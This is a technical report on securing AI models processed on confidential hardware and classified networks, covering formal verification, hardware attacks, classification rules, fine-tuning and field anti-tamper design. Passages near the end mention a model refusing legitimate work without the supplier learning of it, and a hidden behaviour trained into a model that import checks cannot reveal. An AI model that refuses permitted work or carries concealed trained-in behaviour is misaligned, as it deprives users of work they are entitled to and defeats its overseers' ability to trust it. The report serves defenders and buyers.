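The proof shows that each kind of step, taken alone, keeps indistinguishable states indistinguishable, and induction extends this to sequences of any length. Testing is poorly suited to this property because a leak shows up only when someone compares two runs, and even a single 64-bit private register has 2⁶⁴ possible values.

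Noninterference covers confidentiality. Isolation also requires integrity, which means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unchanged.

### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

The most important example in commercial use is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine. It is a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that keeps parts of a system apart and leaves all other decisions to other software. The larger Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to start and how much memory each gets, but it must call the engine to perform any operation that touches a virtual machine's data. The engine checks every request and controls the tables that map each virtual machine's addresses to physical memory.

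AWS designed the engine for verification from the start and wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every logical step. The models and proofs totalled about 260,000 lines in December 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) and about 330,000 by 2026 (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026).

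Nobody has to read every line of the proof to trust the result, because only a small part of a proof assistant's code can accept a statement as a theorem. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an off-the-shelf laptop checked a quarter-million-line version of the proof in half an hour.

#### How the proof works

1. **Meaning.** The team defined μRust, a subset of Rust in which every instruction has a precise mathematical meaning. It leaves out features that are hard to reason about.
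2. **Contracts.** For each call to the engine, the team wrote down what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, if a running virtual processor asks to turn itself on, the engine returns the error "AlreadyOn" and changes nothing else.
3. **Code.** Working backwards through the code, the proof finds the least that must be true for each operation to succeed. For the sum x + y of two 8-bit numbers, that is x + y ≤ 255. The proof then shows that the contract guarantees this.
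4. **Refinement.** The team wrote a simpler model in which each call is a single step, and connected it by proof to the detailed contracts.
5. **Isolation.** The team proved confidentiality and integrity using the simpler model.

The third stage also shows that the verified code always finishes and has no runtime errors, including memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. AWS separately used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks that stop processor cores from interfering with each other.

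#### What the proof leaves out

Mulligan's announcement describes the correctness proof as covering "all operations", but Becker and colleagues later gave a narrower list: the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls and part of the code that handles failed memory accesses and instructions. The team still plans to extend the proof to PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices.

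GPUs are PCI devices, so the proof doesn't yet cover the code that would connect an accelerator to a virtual machine. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) says that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design", but lists this separately from the properties AWS has proved. The claim about accelerators therefore depends on engineering, contracts and audits. AWS describes the proof's scope and assumptions in a technical white paper, which a buyer should check for changes.

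Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. If the compiler mistranslated a check, the running engine could leak data despite a valid proof about its source code. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, most customers must trust that the theorems match AWS's descriptions of them.

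The engine runs only on Amazon's Graviton5 processors, so it can't protect the agency's AMD servers. But it shows that a cloud company can verify software that customers use every day, and the agency can cite it as a precedent when asking Intel and AMD for similar proofs.

### From seL4 to confidential computing

Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Its developers proved in Isabelle/HOL that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. Later work added proofs of integrity and confidentiality, but a proof for one type of processor doesn't automatically carry over to another. The seL4 Foundation reports that the verification company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

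Amazon Science says the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of seL4. There is also good evidence from CompCert, a C compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* cites researchers who tested many compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages.

Ferraiuolo et al. (2017) built Komodo, which moves enclave management out of the processor and into a small verified program. Komodo still relies on the hardware to encrypt memory and separate address spaces.

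Linux's hypervisor, KVM, was too large to verify in the same way as seL4. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split it into a small core and a larger set of services that the core doesn't trust, and called the result SeKVM. The core, a few thousand lines long, controls access to virtual machines' data, so proving it correct is enough to establish security properties for the whole hypervisor. This takes far less work than verifying all of KVM. The Nitro design divides its software in a similar way.

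Proofs about KVM also had to account for processors that reorder memory operations to save time. One core may see another's writes out of program order, which can break code that looks correct. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes confidentiality and integrity proofs for a KVM model with and without this reordering.

In 2022, researchers from Columbia University and Arm verified firmware for Arm CCA, which protects virtual machines called realms. The hypervisor still allocates memory to realms but can't read it, so the proof had to allow for hostile allocation requests at any time. The proof covered firmware that runs on several cores at once and is written in C and assembly. A buyer would still need to know whether a chip uses that firmware or a modified version.

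Work on RISC-V, an open processor design, is less complete. In *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code*, Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues (2026) verified parts of the memory system, including the page allocator, in ACE, a security monitor for confidential virtual machines.

#### The Intel TDX attestation design

Formal work on TDX has focused on attestation. In 2021, Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer modelled TDX attestation in ProVerif, the protocol-checking tool later used on attested TLS. They found subtle inconsistencies in Intel's specifications that could have led engineers to implement attestation incorrectly. After resolving these in their model, they proved that an attacker on the network could neither learn the protected secret nor forge a report.

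That proof covers the design but not the TDX module's code. It also assumes that the attestation key stays secret, but TEE.fail later extracted such a key from an up-to-date machine.

A proof of the module's code could help with another kind of flaw. A noninterference proof would probably expose leaks like the bug found in 2026, which let a malicious virtual machine read the module's memory one bit at a time.

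### How AI has changed the cost

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the years of expert work that such proofs used to require, such as the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

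The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. For each of 239 test entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Testing alone could never establish this, because even a 16-byte input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

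Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), more than 500 times the length of the Nitro proof. A typical program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof assistant Rocq checks these lines, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. But people still have to read the theorem and the model of the computer, because Rocq can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

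Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

Unlike Nitro's proofs, these cover compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. They are weaker in other ways, because they apply only to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas the agency's servers use x86 processors and run many threads. They also don't establish isolation, since a program that printed all the agency's secret documents and then exited normally would satisfy the theorem.

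The comparison with seL4 therefore exaggerates the fall in cost, since seL4's developers proved that a whole kernel meets its specification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is a closer match. It uses AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, on RISC-V. Together the two projects make it reasonable for the agency to ask for proofs that would have been too expensive a few years ago.

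Verification could sensibly start with the code that reads attestation reports. This code handles data from untrusted machines, and a proof that it cannot crash would rule out the memory errors that make such parsers dangerous. The agency and supplier could next ask for a proof that the training program writes only the expected adapter matrices, in the expected shapes. Both properties are short enough for people to check. If AI can also repair proofs with little effort after each software update, verification will be much easier to maintain.

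### Attacks that break a proof's assumptions

Many of the attacks described earlier would work even against perfectly verified software, because they make the hardware behave in ways the proof assumes it cannot. In DDRop, for example, the TDX module correctly issues the writes that clear a new table, but the interposer stops them from reaching memory. The virtual machine would be exposed even though a proof about the module would still be valid.

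The table lists the assumption that each attack would violate if someone verified the affected software in the usual way.

| Attack | Assumption it violates | What stronger assurance would need |
|---|---|---|
| DDRop | A write to memory takes effect | Memory that detects old data |
| Battering RAM | Different addresses refer to different memory cells | The same |
| Fabricked and Mior | The security processor's writes reach the intended memory | Routing that the host can't change, included in the model |
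| RMPocalypse | Only authorised writes can reach the page-ownership table | A model of the table's protection from the moment the chip starts |
| BreakFAST | Moving a page changes only ordinary memory | A model that includes device controls |
| Staleus | The cores and the security processor see the same current data | A model of the caches and the settings that control them |
| SKYFALL | A virtual machine's data in the cache is unreadable by others | Hardware that reliably clears the data |
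| Heracles and TEE.fail | The observer learns nothing from encrypted memory | Encryption that doesn't repeat, or an observer who can see ciphertext |
| TDXRay | The observer can't see page accesses or cache timing | Software with the same access pattern for every secret |

A more detailed model can help with some of these. If engineers had modelled AMD's routing settings as something a hostile host could change, the proof would have failed, and that failure could have led them to the Fabricked vulnerability before an attacker found it. But no proof can make an interposer deliver a missing write, so the agency still needs either hardware that detects the missing write or a locked room that keeps attackers away from the machine.

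Timing is harder because it depends on details that chip makers rarely publish. Most operating systems keep programs' memory separate but don't stop one program from affecting another's speed. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes work at UNSW Sydney on "time protection", which aims to close the timing channels this creates. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how the company limits what customers share on its servers. These limits reduce the risk but are separate from the Isolation Engine's proof.

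### Why no proof covers the whole service

Nobody has published a proof that follows an analyst's prompt from arrival to answer. Such a proof would have to cover the isolation software, the operating system inside the virtual machine, the GPU driver, the GPU's firmware, the inference program and the model.

Outsiders can't prove the GPU's firmware correct without its code and a description of the hardware it controls, and Gu and colleagues note that the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system is the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. NVIDIA could prove the firmware correct itself and publish the theorems, but customers would still want an independent party to check that the theorems apply to the firmware on sale.

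Inference programs are easier to inspect but change quickly. They combine many libraries and run many threads, so no-crash proofs for single-threaded programs don't apply to them. On SEV-SNP, a proof must also account for the hypervisor interrupting the virtual machine between any two steps and changing anything it legitimately controls.

It isn't clear what to prove about the model itself. The agency fine-tunes the model to reflect the secret documents in its answers, so the permitted disclosures must include those answers. The noninterference theorem then holds even if an answer quotes a document that the analyst shouldn't see. A proof could guarantee that the service uses the right adapter and sends the answer only to the analyst who asked, but not that the text is harmless, because nobody has precisely defined a harmless answer.

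Combining separate proofs takes further work. For example, if the driver's proof assumes that the GPU writes only to one buffer, someone must prove this about the GPU's firmware and hardware, using the same definition of the buffer. The two proofs may also use different tools and describe the computer differently. Sison discusses a version of this problem in seL4, where researchers still need to connect proofs about the kernel to proofs about the programs that run on it.

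### How to judge a claim of "formally verified"

To judge a claim that isolation software has been proved correct, a buyer should ask the maker for the theorem, its assumptions and the exact version of the software it covers.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What does the theorem guarantee? | Confidentiality and integrity, precisely defined | "Security" in general, or only the absence of crashes |
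| Who is the observer? | The host's software as well as other virtual machines | Only other customers |
| What may the system disclose? | A short published list | No list, or an exception for all output |
| Does the proof cover code or a design? | The code on sale, with a list of calls not yet covered | A protocol diagram or a research prototype |
| Does it cover the compiled program? | Yes, or the maker names the compiler as an assumption | The maker doesn't know |
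| What must the hardware do? | Specific assumptions about memory, caches, devices and start-up settings | "The hardware is correct" |
| Does it cover side channels? | The maker names the timing and access patterns it includes | The maker treats memory isolation as protection against all leaks |
| Are there gaps in the proof? | A complete list of unproved statements | Steps marked "sorry" in Isabelle or "Admitted" in Rocq, which mean that someone skipped the proof |
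| Can outsiders check it? | They can read the theorem and rerun the proof | Only a summary is public |
| Does it match the running machine? | A reproducible build connects the verified source to the attested measurement | The proof covers an earlier release |

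## Running models on classified networks

The agency's documents are classified, so US rules specify which buildings, networks and staff may handle them. An official also has to accept the remaining risk in writing before the system can run, and can use attestation reports and proofs as evidence when deciding.

### Levels and compartments

The United States has three classification levels, based on the harm a disclosure could do to national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the thresholds as "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Readers must have a clearance at the right level and need the information for their work. Agencies put material from especially sensitive sources into compartments, each with its own access list. Nuclear weapons design information falls into a separate legal category, Restricted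 Data.

A label therefore has two parts, a level l and a set of compartments C. One label covers another under this condition:

(l₁, C₁) ≥ (l₂, C₂) when l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned this into two rules for computers. A program may read a file only if the program's label covers the file's label. It may write to a file only if the file's label covers the program's, so it can't copy secrets into files that people with less access can read. An analyst cleared for Secret and programme A can read general Secret reports and programme A's files, but not a file that also draws on programme B.

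### The rules that bind a system

| Rule | What it controls | What it means for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department cloud impact levels | Which clouds may hold which data | Level 2 is for public and low-risk data, 4 and 5 for controlled unclassified data, and 6 for Secret |
| Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 | How intelligence agencies accept risk in computer systems | An official must authorise the system and keep reviewing it |
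| ICD 705 | Rooms for compartmented intelligence | The servers and the analysts' screens must be in an accredited room |
| NIST Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5 | A catalogue of security controls | The agency selects controls and shows that they work |
| Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 | Cryptography on national security systems | AES with 256-bit keys, and post-quantum key exchange and signatures |

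The first row applies to Defense Department systems and the next two to intelligence agencies. The levels above 6 are less settled. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

From January 2027, the NSA will require most new equipment for national security systems to support the new cryptographic algorithms, but TEE attestation reports still commonly use elliptic-curve signatures. An agency should ask whether its servers qualify for an exception before ordering them.

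An authorization to operate is an official's formal decision to accept a system's risk and let it run. The agency first rates how much harm would follow if the system leaked data, gave corrupted results or stopped. It then selects and installs controls, and an independent assessor tests them. After reading the results, the official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. In September 2025, the Defense Department announced a new process meant to rely more on automated and continuous checks.

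Renting a classified cloud covers only part of this work. AWS has a provisional authorization for Level 6 from the Defense Information Systems Agency, so a customer can reuse the evidence about guards, power and hardware. The customer still needs its own authorization for the virtual machine, the model and the user accounts. SiliconANGLE (2021) lists ICD 503 and Revision 4 of NIST's catalogue, a revision NIST has since replaced, as the basis for accrediting AWS's Top Secret cloud.

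An American authorization doesn't bind an ally. Britain also has three levels, but they are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and most government work is Official. NATO has four levels, and the lowest, NATO Restricted, has no direct US equivalent. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, NATO approved its services for that level in every member state after Spain's National Cryptologic Centre evaluated them. One country's evaluation therefore covered the whole alliance, but only at the lowest level. If the agency wants to let British or Spanish analysts use its Secret system, both governments will have to agree to the terms.

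### The usual architecture

Compartmented intelligence has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building with controlled entry, alarms and soundproofing, where visitors leave their phones outside. Ordinary Secret documents need an approved room but not a SCIF. The agency would need a SCIF if programmes A and B are intelligence compartments.

An air-gapped network can still be large. AWS describes its Secret Region as an air-gapped cloud, and customers reach it over networks at the same classification level. Encryption devices protect the links between buildings, and everyone who administers the machines has a security clearance.

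Data enters through a data diode, typically an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Because the receiver can't send anything back, it can't request missing data. The sender therefore adds redundant data or sends the file twice, and the receiver checks a hash at the end. At one gigabit per second, the supplier's 400-gigabyte model would take about 53 minutes to cross once.

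Data leaves a classified network through a cross-domain solution, an approved device that filters data passing between networks of different classification. It might accept only simple text, check the label, search for forbidden terms, rebuild the file without hidden fields and hold it for a person to review. These checks work well for short, structured messages but badly for model weights, because neither a filter nor a person can tell what information the weights contain.

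### A model update from supplier to analyst

Suppose the supplier releases an improved version of the agency's model.

1. The supplier encrypts the weights, signs them, and lists the hash of every file and the software needed to run them.
2. The agency tests the model on an unclassified copy of its system, using public documents. A fault is much easier to investigate here because the supplier's engineers can see it.
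3. The files cross the diode, or a courier carries them on new drives.
4. A quarantined computer on the classified side checks the signatures and scans for malware. It accepts weights only in a format that can't contain executable code, because some common model formats can run a program when opened.
5. A transfer officer approves the import and records it. Any drive that has touched the classified network stays there until someone destroys it.
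6. The agency loads the model on a spare server and tests it on classified questions. It also retrains its adapters for the new version.
7. The agency's security staff decide whether the change needs a new authorization or fits the existing one. Both parties then add the new hashes to the key-release policy.
8. The agency moves analysts over in groups and keeps the old version until the new one has proved reliable.

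In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security, carrying the weights of o3, a reasoning model, in locked metal briefcases (Vox, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The guards protected the weights in transit, but once the model is installed, the supplier has to rely on the customer's security or on a TEE.

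The fourth step can't reveal a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model. Fault reports also reach the supplier slowly, because a reviewer first has to remove anything classified.

### Whether a TEE belongs inside a guarded building

#### The case for it

Clearances don't prevent every insider leak. Edward Snowden was a cleared systems administrator when he copied NSA documents in 2013. A working TEE would keep the agency's host administrators from reading prompts or weights, but it wouldn't stop analysts from copying text they are allowed to see.

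A TEE can also help separate compartments. Two programmes could each have a confidential virtual machine with its own keys, and administrators without access to either programme's files could run both machines. Since NVIDIA's confidential mode generally takes up a whole GPU server, the programmes would be on separate servers anyway, which removes most side channels between them.

The supplier has the most to gain from secure inference, because its model sits for years in a building it can't freely enter, and ordinary government security rules mainly protect the government's own secrets.

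#### The case against relying on it

The physical attacks described earlier are harder to carry out inside a SCIF, but the people best placed to try them are the insiders the TEE is meant to exclude. The agency should require two people from different teams to be present whenever anyone opens a rack.

The hardware also has a long supply chain outside the United States. Attestation shows that a chip has a key its maker vouches for, but not whether anybody altered the circuit board along the way.

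Attestation also normally depends on outside services, because verifiers download certificates, reference values and lists of revoked keys from the chip makers. An air-gapped verifier can't do this, so the agency would have to bring signed copies in through the diode. The policy suggested earlier rejects revocation lists more than 24 hours old, so the agency would need to transfer new ones daily. Weekly transfers would be simpler, but the verifier could then accept a stolen key for another six days.

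Patches take the same route as models, with testing and approval at each stage. Classified sites would therefore wait even longer than the months that customers already wait for some fixes, such as AMD's fix for Mior.

#### Who holds the supplier's key

In the design described so far, the supplier runs its own key service. An air-gapped server can't reach that service, so it has to move inside the facility. The supplier could load its key into a tamper-resistant device, seal the device and install it in the facility with a policy that both parties have signed.

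If the policy expires every month unless the supplier renews it, the supplier can switch the model off by doing nothing. The US government objects to suppliers having that kind of control. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and argued in court that the company might manipulate software updates to interfere with military operations. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it has no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them. S&P Global reports that the government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without consent, but said an audit was under way.

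The agency should therefore insist on a policy without an expiry date. The supplier could still reject new programs but couldn't withdraw a version it had already delivered. The agency also needs to be able to raise the minimum firmware version without the supplier's signature, or a commercial dispute could leave it unable to enforce a security fix. This wouldn't weaken the supplier's protection as long as the agency could only raise the minimum.

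#### What official guidance covers

In May 2025, the NSA, other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security that recommends processing data in secure enclaves. The guidance is general and doesn't settle how much weight an authorizing official should give a TEE on a classified network. NIST has also published general-use material on hardware-based confidential computing.

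A TEE is best treated as one more layer of security, which lets an agency trust its administrators with less. It doesn't justify putting Secret and Top Secret work on the same server, because one firmware flaw could then expose Top Secret data to people cleared only for Secret.

### Fine-tuning on classified data

The Pentagon wants commercial models to be trained on classified data, as well as run on classified networks. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reported in March 2026 that officials were discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models. It warned that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves".

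The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* gives more detail from that report. A copy of the model and the classified data would be brought together in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials planned to test the approach first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The agency could likewise rehearse its whole fine-tuning procedure on public documents first.

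The account comes from one unnamed defense official and describes a plan, so it doesn't establish that any company has trained on classified text. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first to provide custom models for national security customers, but a custom model isn't necessarily trained on classified documents. Owning the data also doesn't settle who owns the trained weights, so the agency's contract should state who does.

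#### How to classify the weights

US rules on derivative classification apply when someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form. An adapter that can reproduce passages from its training documents fits that description. The cautious rule is to give it a label that covers every document used:

label(adapter) = (highest level of any document, all their compartments combined)

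If the agency trains on 9,999 general Secret reports and one Top Secret report from programme B, the adapter is Top Secret and belongs to programme B. One misfiled document could put the adapter off limits to most analysts or, if the document's label is too low, expose a secret to all of them. Labels are not always reliable. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a pilot in October 2026 to manage classification with AI, and that the memo behind it attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

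The supplier's base model starts out unclassified, and the supplier keeps the original. The copy on the classified network normally can't be returned, because someone could have hidden classified data in the file or elsewhere on the drive. Keeping the adapter separate at least makes it clear which file was trained on the documents.

#### Whether the weights can ever be released

A reviewer can prepare a classified report for release by reading it and removing the sensitive lines, but nobody can review 43 million model weights that way. Extraction tests and differential privacy provide some evidence about leakage, but classification levels depend on the harm disclosure would cause, so an official would still have to decide how much leakage to accept.

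Waiting for the adapter to be declassified may not help much either, because derived material normally takes the latest declassification date among its sources. One recent report could keep an adapter classified for decades after the other sources become public. If the agency needs a model it can share, it should train a new adapter on documents that are already releasable.

#### Why one model can't serve every clearance

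Separate adapters also fit Bell and LaPadula's rules. If the agency instead trained one model on everything and taught it to refuse questions above a user's clearance, every answer to an analyst with a lower clearance would pass information to a lower classification level, which the rules forbid.

Even a low error rate would cause regular leaks. The 500 analysts send about 25,000 prompts a day. If 1% of those touched on restricted matters and the model handled 99% of them correctly, it would leak two or three times a day, even if nobody was trying to trick it.

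*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) includes an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured. An analyst working on Iraq should not be reading about covert sources in Asia, but could ask a model trained on all the agency's files for the sources' real names.

The usual alternative is retrieval, the document search described earlier. German describes systems that give each group of users a separate library, so the Iraq analyst's searches can't return files on China. The service can erase the retrieved text when the session ends.

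Specialists disagree about how to arrange the libraries. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) cites Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions, who prefers one index that filters results by the user's access rights, because separate libraries can lose context and are harder to run. However, one mistake in the filter could expose the entire collection. A separate library for each compartment is safer for the agency, and filters inside each library can handle finer distinctions. In either design, the filter has to run before any text reaches the model.

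### Classified AI systems in use

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its Secret and more highly classified networks. Breaking Defense lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, and notes that some were still finalising their contracts. Commercial models were already running at these levels. AWS has offered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud through Bedrock, its service for hosting models, with authority to operate there.

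AWS also opened a Secret cloud region, Secret-West, to defence contractors at the end of June. *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that many contractors struggle to turn a prototype into a classified product because they have nowhere suitable to test it. Users need clearances and approved facilities. AWS is offering up to $20 million to help companies build products for the region, and on the day of the launch it also announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). If the agency's supplier has the right clearances, it could use such a region to rehearse updates under realistic restrictions. A second Secret region also lets customers keep a service running when one region fails (AWS, *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*).

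Nuclear weapons work needs another authorization. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, launched an AWS-based cloud for Secret Restricted Data in June. NNSA (2026) says it is the first cloud authorized for such data across the whole organisation, and that it will host AI research, engineering and simulation. The announcement doesn't mention confidential computing.

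CoreWeave, a company that rents GPUs to AI developers, plans to put its platform inside existing SCIF-accredited data centres. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. This could suit an agency that needs many GPUs but can't wait for a new building. The companies announced the project only in July, so a buyer should ask which sites are accredited now, at what level, and whether the GPUs run in confidential mode.

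Dedicating hardware to classified work also takes it away from other users. Scientists had been using Venado for a wide range of research, and Vox reports that moving it to the secure network cut off several of their projects. This was one reason the laboratory ordered two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

### What suppliers can see

A supplier can see little of how its model is used on an air-gapped network. In June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using Claude in its targeting system, Maven. Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't "know exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision and that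 he believed this principle was obeyed. The Next Web objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed. The objection is sound, because a company can write that rule into a contract but can't confirm compliance without records from the customer.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company's models run only in the cloud, that it operates and updates its own safety classifiers there, and that cleared OpenAI staff are involved. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

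Outsiders can't check how well that works. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract, which the publication obtained through a lawsuit. The amendment provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, but the government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they don't yet include those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the absence is weak evidence about what the two companies can see.

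The government may also want a model that behaves differently from the public one. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document requesting versions with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. An agency should settle in its contract, before delivery, how the model will handle refusals, because the supplier may never learn that the model is refusing legitimate work.

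In the example, the supplier could employ a few cleared people to review flagged prompts inside the agency's facility. They could tell the supplier that misuse had occurred, in words the agency's security office had approved, and take nothing else out. This gives the supplier better information than anonymous totals, but it also lets the supplier's staff see some of the agency's secrets, which the agency bought the TEE partly to prevent. The agency should therefore choose which prompts they may open.

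The dispute with Anthropic shows why the agency shouldn't depend on one supplier either. The Pentagon began moving its classified work to other companies' models after the two sides fell out in February. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September a senior official put the move at about 90% complete. By then, a federal judge in California had overturned one of the two supply-chain designations, but the other, under a different law, was still in force. The official also called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. An agency that changes supplier has to retrain all its fine-tuned adapters, so it should keep the documents, source records and test questions in a form that works with any model.

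## Putting models on military equipment in the field

A computer in a vehicle, aircraft or forward post has no guarded building around it, so an enemy can capture it and take it to a laboratory. It may lose contact with headquarters for weeks, and it has to stay within the power and weight the vehicle can spare.

Suppose the agency wants a model in its reconnaissance vehicles to translate messages and answer questions about enemy equipment. Eight B200 GPUs can draw about 8 kilowatts, while NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles, draws 40 to 130 watts. At four bits per weight, the agency's model takes up 100 gigabytes, which would just fit in Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory. But if the model used all its weights for every token, Thor would generate fewer than three tokens per second, because it reads memory at 273 gigabytes per second.

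An 8-billion-parameter model would need only 4 gigabytes and could run much faster. Anyone who captured the vehicle would also get the supplier's small model instead of its best one. The agency should train the vehicle's adapter only on documents the crew needs. If it uses answers from its large fine-tuned model as training text, secrets could pass into the small model, which would then need the same classification as the large one.

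### Erasing keys when someone opens the box

The interposer attacks described earlier need access to a running server. Someone who captures a vehicle has that access and months to cut open the chip packages, so the vehicle should destroy its keys before the captor can reach them. Erasing a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and makes the encrypted files unreadable, while overwriting a one-terabyte drive at 2 gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes.

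FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels of physical security. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises them:

| Level | Physical protection it adds | Value in a captured vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Almost none |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering, and an opaque covering | Little, because nobody friendly will inspect it |
| 3 | A strong case that detects opened covers and immediately erases unprotected secrets | Useful, though a captor may drill in elsewhere |
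| 4 | Detection over the whole enclosure, and protection against induced faults and abnormal operating conditions | The best of the four |

The agency should aim for level 4, but that certificate may cover only a small module that holds keys. The decrypted weights are in the main computer's memory, so the module's alarm must also cut that computer's power. Memory chips can keep data briefly after losing power, especially when cold, so the memory needs encryption too.

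The sensors need a battery to work while the vehicle is parked, and the module should erase its keys before the battery runs out. Heat or vibration could also set off a false alarm that erases the keys and leaves the crew without the model. The agency should test the enclosure in a moving vehicle and keep a way to reload keys at a secure base.

A crew member can carry part of the key on a removable token. If the module holds a random value a and the token holds b, the computer can calculate the key as a ⊕ b, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Neither value alone reveals the key. This protects the key in a parked or abandoned vehicle, but not in one captured with its crew and the token.

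NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3, 2019) covers sensitive but unclassified information, and warns that meeting the standard doesn't by itself make a module secure. Secret documents need equipment approved for classified use. Buyers of unclassified systems should look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate, because NIST scheduled certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 to move to its historical list after 21 September 2026.

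The US Department of Defense's policy for weapons programmes, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper work as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information. A programme's plan covers its protections, how to evaluate them and how to manage keys. Military departments must arrange evaluations independent of the programme, and officials must confirm the protections before export.

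The policy may not cover the supplier's weights. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* says critical program information normally means capabilities unique to the Defense Department. A military adapter might qualify, but an ordinary commercial model probably wouldn't. The supplier should put its own anti-tamper requirements in the contract.

### Expiring keys and escaping signals

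A key can also expire without a network connection. The tamper-resistant module has a battery-powered clock and erases the key on a set day, such as day 35 for a 30-day patrol. It must treat a stopped clock as tampering. Expiry doesn't help if a captor extracts the key first, because the captor can copy it and use it on any computer.

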